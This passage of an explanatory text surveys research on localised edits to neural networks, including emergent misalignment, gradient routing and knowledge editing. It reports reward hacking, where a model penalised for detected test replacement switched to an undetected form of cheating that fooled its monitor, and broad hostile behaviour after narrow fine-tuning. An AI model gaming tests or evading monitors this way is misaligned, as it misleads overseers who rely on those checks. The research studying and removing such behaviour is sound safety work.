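Here θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight and π(answer) is the probability the model gives to an answer it has written. They proved that the average gradient on a weight can't exceed √*F*<sub>*i*</sub> times a factor that depends on the training signal. A weight with a low *F*<sub>*i*</sub> can therefore receive only a small correction unless that factor is large.

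They then trained only the highest-scoring weights of a small Qwen model on mathematics and froze the rest. Training 0.1 per cent of the weights achieved 85 per cent of the improvement from training all of them, and training 5 per cent achieved 99 per cent. Random sets of the same size did much worse. The method needs no description of what any weight does, so it counts as a blind way to choose where an edit goes. But the score does not depend on the reward, so it would pick the same weights whether the developer wanted to make the model better or worse at mathematics. It therefore finds sensitive weights rather than weights that belong to a particular behaviour.

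### Building on circuits that already exist

A small change to a network can have a large effect if the network already contains most of what a task requires. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit, or set of connected units, that a Llama model uses to keep track of which object is in which box. Fine-tuned versions of the model were better at this but relied largely on the same circuit. An earlier study by Samyak Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning could appear to remove an ability from a small network while leaving the ability mostly intact. A little more training then brought it back.

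The chain rule gives a reason to expect gradient training to change some connections more than others. Suppose that two paths both respond to a spider, one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with weights of 0.1 and 0.1, and that the correct output is 1. Each path contributes the product of its weights, so the output is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 and the error is −0.74. Each weight's gradient is the error multiplied by the other weight on its path, which gives −0.37 on the strong path and −0.074 on the weak one. A step of 0.4 increases the strong path's contribution by 0.17 and the weak path's by 0.0068. Either path could have learned to produce the correct output, but the stronger one gains 25 times as much. A path whose weights were both zero would never receive any correction.

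Training favours strong paths, but different training runs may not favour the same ones. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared separately trained reinforcement learning models and found that their weight changes were almost at right angles to one another. From this it concluded that the models had strengthened different "circuit shortcuts" for the same task. The weight changes in supervised models were more similar in direction.

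That is compatible with the finding that visible changes fall in similar places from run to run, because two runs can change the same weights in different directions. If one run changes two weights by (+1, +1) and another changes them by (+1, −1), the directions are at right angles. *Sparsity Curse* infers a difference between circuits from the directions of weight changes, which is less direct than tracing what the circuits do. If the inference is right, an edit can have a repeatable effect on behaviour while its physical form differs each time, much as the physical form of the concept of a spider differs from animal to animal.

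### Emergent misalignment

Strengthening an existing circuit is risky if the circuit affects more than the behaviour the trainer has in mind. For example, in 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do with great power. They called this emergent misalignment. An open Qwen model trained on the same data showed a weaker effect.

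The best-known rate of misaligned answers, about 20 per cent, comes from a small set of selected questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the rate was only 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance, and suggests that the selection inflated the higher figure. But none of these questions invited a harmful answer, so even 6 per cent is a serious side effect.

Betley and colleagues used two controls to find out which part of the data caused the misalignment. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so training on code wasn't enough. A model trained on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class didn't become misaligned either. The code in that control was just as flawed, so the misaligned model must have learned something from the assistant misleading the user.

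A later paper, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reports that the first of these controls, secure code, also causes some loss of alignment. It cites a finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in some models. It therefore measures emergent misalignment as the difference in the rate of misaligned answers between the insecure and secure versions. In a hypothetical case where 12 per cent of answers were misaligned after insecure code and 3 per cent after secure code, the flaws in the code would account for 9 percentage points.

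The effect doesn't require changes throughout the network. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with new sets of narrowly harmful examples in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues then used a much smaller intervention on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, freezing the original weights and training rank-1 adapters on nine of its layers. This was enough to spread harmful behaviour well beyond the training topic. A rank-1 adapter adds to a weight matrix the product of one column of numbers and one row, so for a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

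Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but cites work in which the measured rate changed a lot when different judges scored the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore tests eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same form, and reports whether the model's answers still make sense.

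*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Narrow training produced misalignment in its experiments, but the size of the change depended on seemingly minor features of the data. A few good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad answers differed in length. After they evened out the lengths, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

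OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small number of correct answers suppresses the misalignment, even if those answers are about a different topic. The correction therefore generalizes as broadly as the misalignment did. But the result in *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason to check whether such corrections depend on the content of the examples or on some superficial feature, and whether they last.

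### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. In follow-up experiments, Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for this kind of narrow solution, using bad medical advice as the training topic. They obtained one by penalizing changes in the model's answers on other topics, measured by KL divergence (how far one set of probabilities has moved from another). Without the penalty, training produced a broad solution, which changed those answers too. The broad solution fitted the training examples better for a given amount of change in the weights, and random changes to the weights degraded it less.

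The network with a shared path behaves similarly. It has a narrow solution, but training finds it only when the loss includes ladders, and the weights have to move further to reach it because they must produce the new behaviour and also cancel its effects elsewhere. If a language model already has a strong path for a general tendency towards harmful answers, training can fit the bad medical advice by strengthening that path, and nothing in the medical examples penalises the spread to other topics.

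It matters where the developer applies the penalty. If the penalty covers the same examples that teach the new behaviour, the two work against each other. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, calculated that training then settles at roughly

*p* = 1/(1 + β) + β*p*₀/(1 + β)

where *p*₀ is the original probability of the desired answer, *p* is its final probability and β is the strength of the penalty. With *p*₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, the final probability is 0.82, however long training goes on. A penalty on other topics avoids this direct conflict.

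Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They tried different learning rate schedules, in case training was missing a better solution nearby. None of the successful runs learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is only moderate evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach, since a schedule they didn't try might work.

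The same study found signs that the model uses shared internal mechanisms for the training topic and the test questions. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions for both. Activations on the test questions before fine-tuning also partly predicted which answers would become misaligned. Both results fit the idea that side effects depend on overlaps already present in the model, but they don't identify the shared tendency.

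*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the internal structures that keep the model aligned. The broad solution would then be easy because it damages structures that the narrow solution has to preserve. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the cause contested and notes that nobody can test the proposed explanations against one another because they come from different training set-ups.

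### Feature interference

Another side effect of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues tried to explain in November 2026. They start from superposition. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, which they write as *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, and an activation is a sum of features with strengths *a*<sub>*i*</sub>. If the network reads off feature *i*, it gets

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ *a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*f*<sub>*i*</sub> · *f*<sub>*j*</sub>)

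where the sum covers all the other features. The first term is the correct strength. The rest is interference, which depends on how closely the other features' directions line up with *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.

General training data are so varied that any two features seldom occur together. Features can therefore share units with little interference, as long as their directions are nearly at right angles. But in a narrow dataset, such as a set of medical records, fever and dosage might appear together in almost every example. Chen and colleagues argue that, when space is short, the network merges the two directions into one. This does not hurt performance on the medical records, and it removes the interference between the two features and leaves more room for the others.

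The merged feature can cause new mistakes later, when an ordinary sentence mentions a fever but no medicine. If the two original directions were at right angles, the merged feature responds as though fever and dosage were each present at half strength. The false dosage signal can then make the model choose the wrong next word, especially where the correct word was only slightly ahead. Suppose the correct word led the next-best word by 0.3 before the merger, and the false dosage signal of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the other word's score. The wrong word now leads by 0.1.

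To test the theory, Chen and colleagues designed an extra term for the loss. Before fine-tuning, they recorded how much higher the model scored each correct word than the alternatives on a varied set of general examples. During fine-tuning, the term penalises large changes in these margins and any case where an alternative scores higher than the correct word. They tried it on 14 tasks with models from the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and measured general ability on 44 other benchmarks.

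Fine-tuning with the new term nearly always preserved more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning, even though both trained on general examples. After training on school mathematics problems, the Mistral model averaged 0.429 on the 44 benchmarks with the new term and 0.391 without it. Its mathematics score was also higher with the term, 0.418 compared with 0.375. The method needs about 1.3 times as much computation.

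Chen and colleagues also counted how often fine-tuning made a rival word overtake the correct one. For a Qwen model trained on three tasks, the new term reduced these new errors by 25.7, 35.4 and 29.9 per cent compared with the average of the other methods. The total number of errors of this kind, old and new, hardly changed on two of the tasks because the original model already made many.

These tests support the method more than the theory. The new term directly penalises overtaking, so overtaking should fall whatever its cause. Chen and colleagues measured the model's outputs and didn't check whether features such as fever and dosage had merged. Their argument for merging also relies on a loss from toy networks that measures how well a network reconstructs its features, whereas fine-tuning reduces errors in predicting words. They studied lost abilities, not emergent misalignment. Merged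 features might also explain how a bad habit spreads between topics, but nobody has shown this.

### Few weights and few behaviours

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this explanation with several others. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task. But neither the size of the weight changes nor the number of changed weights consistently predicted how much a model forgot.

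The best predictor was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. Two equally accurate models can differ on this measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and might end at 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses B might end at 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both new models are right 99 per cent of the time, but the divergence from the original is 0.14 for the reinforcement learning model and 2.33 for the supervised one.

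Shenfeld and colleagues studied this more closely in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. If the digit was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so the network could succeed in many ways. The divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, recognising items of clothing. In the language models it accounted for 71 per cent.

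Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used a set of correct labels calculated to change a small network's answers as little as possible. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from the answers the network learned to give, and a developer can choose those answers without knowing which weights will change.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to precision because one weight can affect many behaviours, and undoing a side effect can require changing many weights. The rank-1 adapters had very few adjustable numbers and still produced broad misalignment. In the network with a shared path, the edit that didn't affect ladders changed twice as many weights as the edit that did. Restricting training to weights chosen in advance, as gradient masks do, therefore makes an edit precise only if those weights have little effect on anything else.

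Low divergence doesn't guarantee a targeted edit either. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task and used it to predict average losses on familiar benchmarks. Those averages could miss a change in how the model treats a single concept.

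## Choosing in advance where a capability will form

A developer who wants to confine an edit to weights that affect nothing else can search a trained network for such weights, or set some aside before training and control what they learn. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. If training has put a network's knowledge of viruses in weights the developer chose, nobody has to search for it. Alex Turner helped develop the method, which later led him to raise his estimate of what genomes can refer to.

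### How gradient routing works

The developer labels some of the training examples, for instance documents about viruses, and picks a region of the network, such as 80 units in each of several layers. During training, every example runs through the whole network. When the program works backwards to calculate the corrections, it applies a mask that depends on the example's label, so a document about viruses can update only the chosen region. After training, the developer can delete the region to remove the knowledge, or make its output stronger or weaker.

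The mask changes the chain rule. Ordinarily, the gradient at a unit *v* is a sum over all the units that receive input from it. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α, which the developer can set separately for each example and connection:

gradient at *v* = Σ α × (∂*u*/∂*v*) × gradient at *u*

Here the sum covers every unit *u* that *v* feeds into. If α is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary gradient descent. If α is 0, no correction passes along that connection. (Byrnes's brainstem, which would stop a predictor from learning while someone imagines a spider, would be a cruder gate of this kind.)

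Suppose a network's response to viruses is *r* + *f*, where *f* comes from the chosen region and *r* from everything else. Both start at 0, the correct response is 1, and each step adds a quarter of the remaining error to every part that the mask allows to change. If every document about viruses has a label, only *f* changes. It rises to 0.25, then to 0.44, and eventually approaches 1. Because *r* is still 0, deleting the region returns the response to 0.

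The developer supplies the labels and chooses the location. The location can be arbitrary because the units there have no role before training.

### Digits and California

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They used 32 numbers to represent each picture of a handwritten digit, routing digits 0–4 to the top 16 and digits 5–9 to the bottom 16. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for digits 5–9 and 0.32 for digits 0–4. For digits 0–4, it produced nearly the same image every time.

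The digits were hard to separate. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 could still encode 0 to 4 well enough for a decoder to reconstruct them with an error of 0.08, presumably because all the digits are made of similar strokes. Gradient routing split them only when the researchers also penalised large values in the encoding. Training on 5 to 9 alone with such a penalty, but without routing, gave a fairly similar split, with errors of 0.11 and 0.27. The penalty therefore probably explains part of the result.

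The researchers then trained a language model with 303 million weights on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", the mask limited the correction to one of the many numbers that the middle layers pass along. After training, the words most closely associated with this number included California, Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had routed only "California". They could make the model write about California by adding a fixed amount to that number.

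Turner's developer, who wanted an AI system to value trees, didn't know where the system would represent them. With gradient routing, the developer could assign trees to a chosen dimension and write a rule in advance that reads it. Cloud and colleagues changed the number in the California dimension rather than reading it, so they didn't test how reliably it shows that the model is dealing with California. The dimension is also only roughly specific to California, so a rule that read it might respond to Oregon too.

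### Removing forests and viruses

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues added extra units to a network, routed the labelled data to those units, and deleted them after training. They tested this on children's stories with a model of 28 million weights. They aimed to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention a forest, a tree or woodland. These stories made up 20 per cent of the data.

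When only some of these stories had labels, gradient routing removed more of the ability than data filtering, which leaves out every labelled example and trains on the rest. This advantage remained after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When all the labels were available, the ability was hardest to restore in the filtered model. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage increased as the researchers routed more data.

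In a larger experiment, the researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 vocabulary items, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). The researchers needed a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary text to repair the general damage.

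They then retrained the model on two of the hazardous texts. Its loss on other hazardous texts was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The hazardous-text increase was 0.17 without the 20 routed items, so deletion had affected more than the vocabulary they chose. But the repair and retraining together had undone most of the initial increase.

### Absorption

Data filtering fails when labels are incomplete because the network still learns from the examples the developer missed. Gradient routing seems less affected. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the chosen region also learns from unlabelled examples, an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the region. These features then help the network predict unlabelled examples on the same topic, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

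In the virus example, suppose labelled and unlabelled documents alternate, starting with a labelled one, and an unlabelled document updates both parts. The first document raises *f* to 0.25, leaving an error of 0.75, so the second raises both *r* and *f* by 0.19. By the time the total response reaches 1, *f* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.3, and deleting the region leaves a response of 0.3. If the developer had filtered out the labelled half and trained on the rest, the network would still have learned the full response of 1.

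Real networks might favour the region more strongly than this, because their paths have several layers and gradient training strengthens already strong paths the most. If labelled examples strengthen the region early, later unlabelled examples should mostly strengthen it further.

Absorption requires the region to be active when the network processes unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which sends each example through one of two experts, one for the special topic and one for everything else. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general expert, so the forest expert couldn't reduce the error on them. Deleting the forest expert then removed none of the network's ability on forest stories unless every forest story had a label.

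### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues revised the method and measured absorption more directly. The original version blocks the error signal as it passes back through the activations, which also changes the updates to other weights. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for weights outside the reserved region. It does this in every layer, whereas the original masks only some layers and lets labelled examples update some of the weights that remain after deletion.

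The developer needs a classifier that sorts the data into three groups. Examples that clearly belong to the unwanted topic update only the reserved weights. For examples that clearly belong to other topics, the program switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain examples train the whole network as usual.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer they reserved 64 of the 2,048 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, for Spanish. When they left 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a classifier's mistakes, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish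 only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

The ratio of these numbers, called leakage, was about 0.7 per cent here. For data filtering it is 100 per cent by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

The researchers also measured how strongly each language would change the weights without masks. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger corrections from Spanish than from English, as expected under absorption. The other weights received corrections of similar size from both languages, so the size of the corrections doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the corrections matters too. Spanish may be an unusually easy case, since much of its vocabulary never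 appears in English stories.

Biology is harder to separate from related subjects. In their other application, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared their method with a lenient filter, which left out only biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows the loss of knowledge as a share of training computation. A value of 38 means that an ordinary model would do equally well with 38 per cent less training computation.

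| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filters improved general knowledge because the freed computation went to training on other articles. All three methods removed nearly all the biology. Masking preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but a developer who could accept removing 95 per cent of the biology instead of 99 would lose much less medicine and chemistry with the lenient filter. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare models that are equally good at the other subjects, and by that measure masking removed more biology than either filter.

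Masking also made the biology slow to relearn. The masked model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning, or about 92 million tokens of biology, to catch up with an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, and the leniently filtered one needed 325. A model that had learned biology normally and then been treated with RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, recovered in 50 steps.

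But the reserved region never held much biology. Even before deletion, the model's knowledge of biology was 85 per cent below the ordinary level, measured by the computation needed to reach it. Most of that knowledge had not formed anywhere in the model, which is fine for a developer who only wants to remove it but not for one who wants to keep a concept and control it. When the researchers also let biology articles update some shared weights, the shortfall was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after.

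### Larger models with removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aimed to build a single network whose capabilities a company could switch on for some customers and off for others. They added a small module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They tested the design on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and above.

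When all the training data was labelled, deleting modules gave much the same result as data filtering at every size. Filtering needs a separate training run for each combination of subjects, so it took five times as much computation for the five combinations in the main comparison. Adding small adapters to a network trained only on general data worked about as well as the modules. Routing had a clear advantage when half of the training data had no labels. After deletion, the model was then as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. With filtering or adapters, it was as good as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through.

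The separation in these models is deliberately incomplete. In the main experiment, half of the batches about a special subject also updated the shared part of the network, because stricter separation made the model less competent at the subject. The modules can also be turned up or down by degrees. Scaling a module's output from 0 to 1 restored performance on its subject to the ordinary level without changing general performance.

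Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect that someone with much more data could recover some of the missing ability. They don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that companies usually give a model before release.

### Routing behaviour in reinforcement learning

A developer may want to remove a bad habit that can be detected only some of the time. Cloud and colleagues studied this with a simulated agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost on a grid of 25 squares. They wanted it to choose the diamond, but the training program could identify only some of the squares, and the agent could tell which ones. When they penalised the agent for reaching a ghost the program could identify, it learned to avoid those ghosts and walk to others nearby.

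They then gave the agent one module for diamonds and one for ghosts, and routed the identified cases to the matching module. After training, using only the diamond module made the agent head for diamonds. When the program could identify 5 per cent of squares, this method worked about as well as the other methods did with 30 per cent. The method depended on the diamond module behaving sensibly by itself, which may not happen in a more complicated agent.

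Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer didn't intend. They gave number puzzles to a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, which had to return both a solution and the program that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by deleting the rule that it must use each number once. Their monitor detected only the replaced tests.

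Penalising detected cheating led the model to stop replacing tests and instead delete the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

Ward and colleagues therefore did not change the reward. They froze the original model and added two sets of new units, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flagged an answer, they updated only the units to be deleted. Other answers updated both sets. During this training the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of its answers. After deletion it cheated in 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent before training, and its solve rate rose by about 16 percentage points in a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible. When the researchers deleted the units without having routed flagged answers to them, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of its answers, so the routing was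 necessary.

This result can be explained without absorption. The model hardly ever cheated in undetected ways during training, perhaps because replacing the test already earned full reward. In some experiments with a smaller model, undetected cheating occurred throughout training, and deleting the disposable units still removed much of it. Absorption might explain that, or those units may have already made cheating so likely that each undetected case changed the rest of the model only slightly. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory experiments they didn't see the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had found.

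The disposable units had learned more than one way to cheat. On a set of programming problems, the model with these units cheated in about 40 per cent of cases by typing in the expected answers, which hadn't been possible in the number puzzles. The rate was 11.5 per cent for the original model and 10 per cent after the units were deleted. But in four of five tests with less familiar instructions, the units added almost no cheating, and deleting them made the model 3 to 7 percentage points worse at the task.

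Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labelled. After routing and deletion, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks even when the prompt told it to, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent. This shows how strongly the method suppressed cheating, though developers don't always want a model to ignore instructions. Without that prompt, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks, so the test barely distinguished between them. Each method had only one training run.

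Routing can fail because it leaves the reward for cheating in place. In one version of a small sorting task, the model cheated on every question, including those where cheating earned no reward, so it never gave an honest answer that training could strengthen. A penalty worked slightly better. Simpler methods can also match routing. When only half of the number puzzles allowed cheating, adding an instruction during training and removing it afterwards worked just as well.

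### Pulling a concept to a chosen direction

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, leave the gradients unmasked and add a term to the loss that pulls a concept to a chosen place. They used very small autoencoders that compress a colour's red, green and blue values and then reconstruct the colour. Inside the network, each colour is an arrow of length 1 in four or five dimensions. They chose the first dimension for red, and for each example labelled as red they added a loss proportional to

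1 − *z* · *v*

where *z* is the colour's arrow and *v* is the chosen direction. An arrow at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) adds 0.4 and one at (1, 0, 0, 0) adds nothing, so training turns red towards the first dimension. A separate term keeps the colours from crowding together. About 83 labels among some 96,000 examples were enough, because the network places similar colours close to each other and the labelled reds brought other reddish colours with them.

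The researchers tested two ways of removing red. In one, they subtracted the part of each activation that pointed towards red. The reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, about what a network would score by answering with medium grey, while the errors for cyan, lime and purple didn't change. In the other, they permanently deleted the weights for the first dimension. That removed red but also raised the error for cyan to 0.34. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, and the network had apparently stored it at the other end of the same dimension.

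To prevent this, they trained a network with five dimensions and added a term that pushed every colour away from red's dimension, so only the pull on labelled examples could keep anything there. Deleting the dimension raised the error for red to 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged. The researchers didn't have to know in advance that cyan was at risk, because the term applied to all colours.

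The main results come from the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs, although subtraction was selective across runs. More importantly, reserving a dimension is easy when a network has to represent only three input values. In a language model, each reserved dimension takes away space that other features would have shared. Fraser and Wielopolski argue that developers would need to anchor only a few safety-relevant concepts, but they haven't shown this in a language model.

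### Training a part to play a causal role

With labels and a location, the developer knows where a concept will be, but not how the network will use it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already addressed this in 2022 with interchange intervention training. The developer writes a causal model of how the network should solve a task and assigns each step to a set of units. Training then gives each set of units the same causal role as its step in the model.

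Suppose a network has to add three numbers, and the developer wants certain units to hold the sum of the first two. The developer runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records those units' activations, then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 with the recorded activations swapped in. If the units hold the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now answer (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. Any other answer counts as an error, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The developer doesn't need to label the units' activity, because the causal model gives the correct answer after each swap.

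Interchange intervention training is close to being an interpretability method. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes a theory in which an explanation of a network is a simplified causal model, which researchers test by making the same kind of swap. The training starts with the explanation and changes the network until it passes that test. This works for addition because people know the steps, but nobody has a comparable causal model of how a network should represent a promise or another person's welfare.

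Gradient routing requires much less understanding. A developer has to recognise documents about viruses, but doesn't have to describe what any unit computes. Seet and colleagues call this controllability, the ability to reliably change a system's behaviour without necessarily understanding the mechanism. A mask isn't an interpretability tool by the definition used so far, because it doesn't discover or describe anything. But it does give the developer a partial map of the network, which an interpretability tool would otherwise have to provide.

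The labels seem to be essential to that map. Roland and colleagues cite work in which researchers encouraged a network to form separate clusters without saying what each should contain. The clusters had smaller circuits but were no more specialised in particular tasks.

### When capabilities overlap

Choosing where a capability forms doesn't make it separable from other capabilities. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If a developer filters out only documents about weapons, the model may still learn enough general biology to work out the rest, but filtering out all biology would also remove useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a smaller part of the overlap, but accept that removing one capability may unavoidably damage another that depends on the same knowledge.

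Their virus experiment and the Wikipedia results both show this kind of damage. Missing labels and overlap also make each other worse. An unlabelled medical article may teach the network some biology, and if absorption works, the reserved region will also absorb some of the article's medical knowledge. Ward and colleagues describe the same risk for behaviour, since honest answers update both sets of new units and deletion can remove skills the model needs.

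Even after a clean removal, the model can still use information that someone gives it. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could get around the deletion by putting the missing biology into a prompt, as other researchers have found with filtered models.

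## What interpretability tools add

Developers who use gradient routing know roughly where a capability is because they chose the place. In most networks, training has already put concepts in places nobody chose. A developer who wants to change one of these networks can search it for the concept first, or can train it on examples of the desired behaviour without looking inside. Knowledge editing, which changes one stored fact without retraining the whole network, allows a good comparison because researchers have tried both approaches on the same models and facts.

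### Three ways to rewrite a fact

Suppose a developer wants to change a language model's answer about where the Space Needle is from Seattle to Paris. Researchers often test edits with false facts like this because the model is unlikely to give the false answer before the edit. Plain fine-tuning trains the model on a sentence stating the new location until it answers "Paris", without searching for where the model stored "Seattle".

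ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) starts by searching for the activations that carry information about a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each sentence, such as one about the Space Needle that should end with "Seattle". In the first run, they recorded the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they added the same noise but restored one layer's activations at one word to their recorded values. If "Seattle" became likely again, those activations carried information about the fact.

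They called this causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last part of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there came from feed-forward layers, which process each word separately.

ROME then treats one feed-forward layer as a lookup table, in which a pattern of activity called a key brings up another pattern called a value. The edit has three steps:

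1. The program records the key that "Space Needle" produces, averaged over several texts that end with the name.
2. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
3. The program changes one weight matrix so that the key brings up the new value.

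The last step uses the formula

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *W* is the old matrix, *k* is the key, *v* is the new value, and *C* records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction that a key can take.

*C* limits the edit's side effects. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and many other subjects have keys near (1, 0). If *C* weighted both directions equally, the edit would shift the output for (1, 0) half as much as the output for the Space Needle. If ordinary text uses the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, the shift for (1, 0) falls to about 1 per cent of the Space Needle's, because the edit then relies almost entirely on the second direction. The program estimates *C* from a sample of Wikipedia without describing what any direction means.

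MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) doesn't look for the fact at all. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trained small editor networks that take the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning and turn it into a better edit. For a single example, a layer's gradient is the product of two lists of numbers, δ*u*ᵀ, where *u* is the layer's input and δ is how the loss changes with each of its outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, but the two lists contain only 20,000 numbers. The editor returns altered versions of them, δ̃ and *ũ*, and the program applies

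*W*′ = *W* − αδ̃*ũ*ᵀ

where α is the step size. The editor starts by returning the lists unchanged, so at first MEND is the same as fine-tuning. It then practises on many edits, and after each one training adjusts the editor to reduce

*L* = *c* × (−log *p*) + KL

Here *p* is the probability of the new answer to a rephrased question, such as "Who is the UK PM?" after an edit about the prime minister of the UK. KL measures how much the edit changed the model's answer to an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms.

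Training an editor in advance makes the edits themselves faster. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND, which uses a trained editor, made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in 98 seconds, while ROME took 12.3 hours.

### Success and side effects

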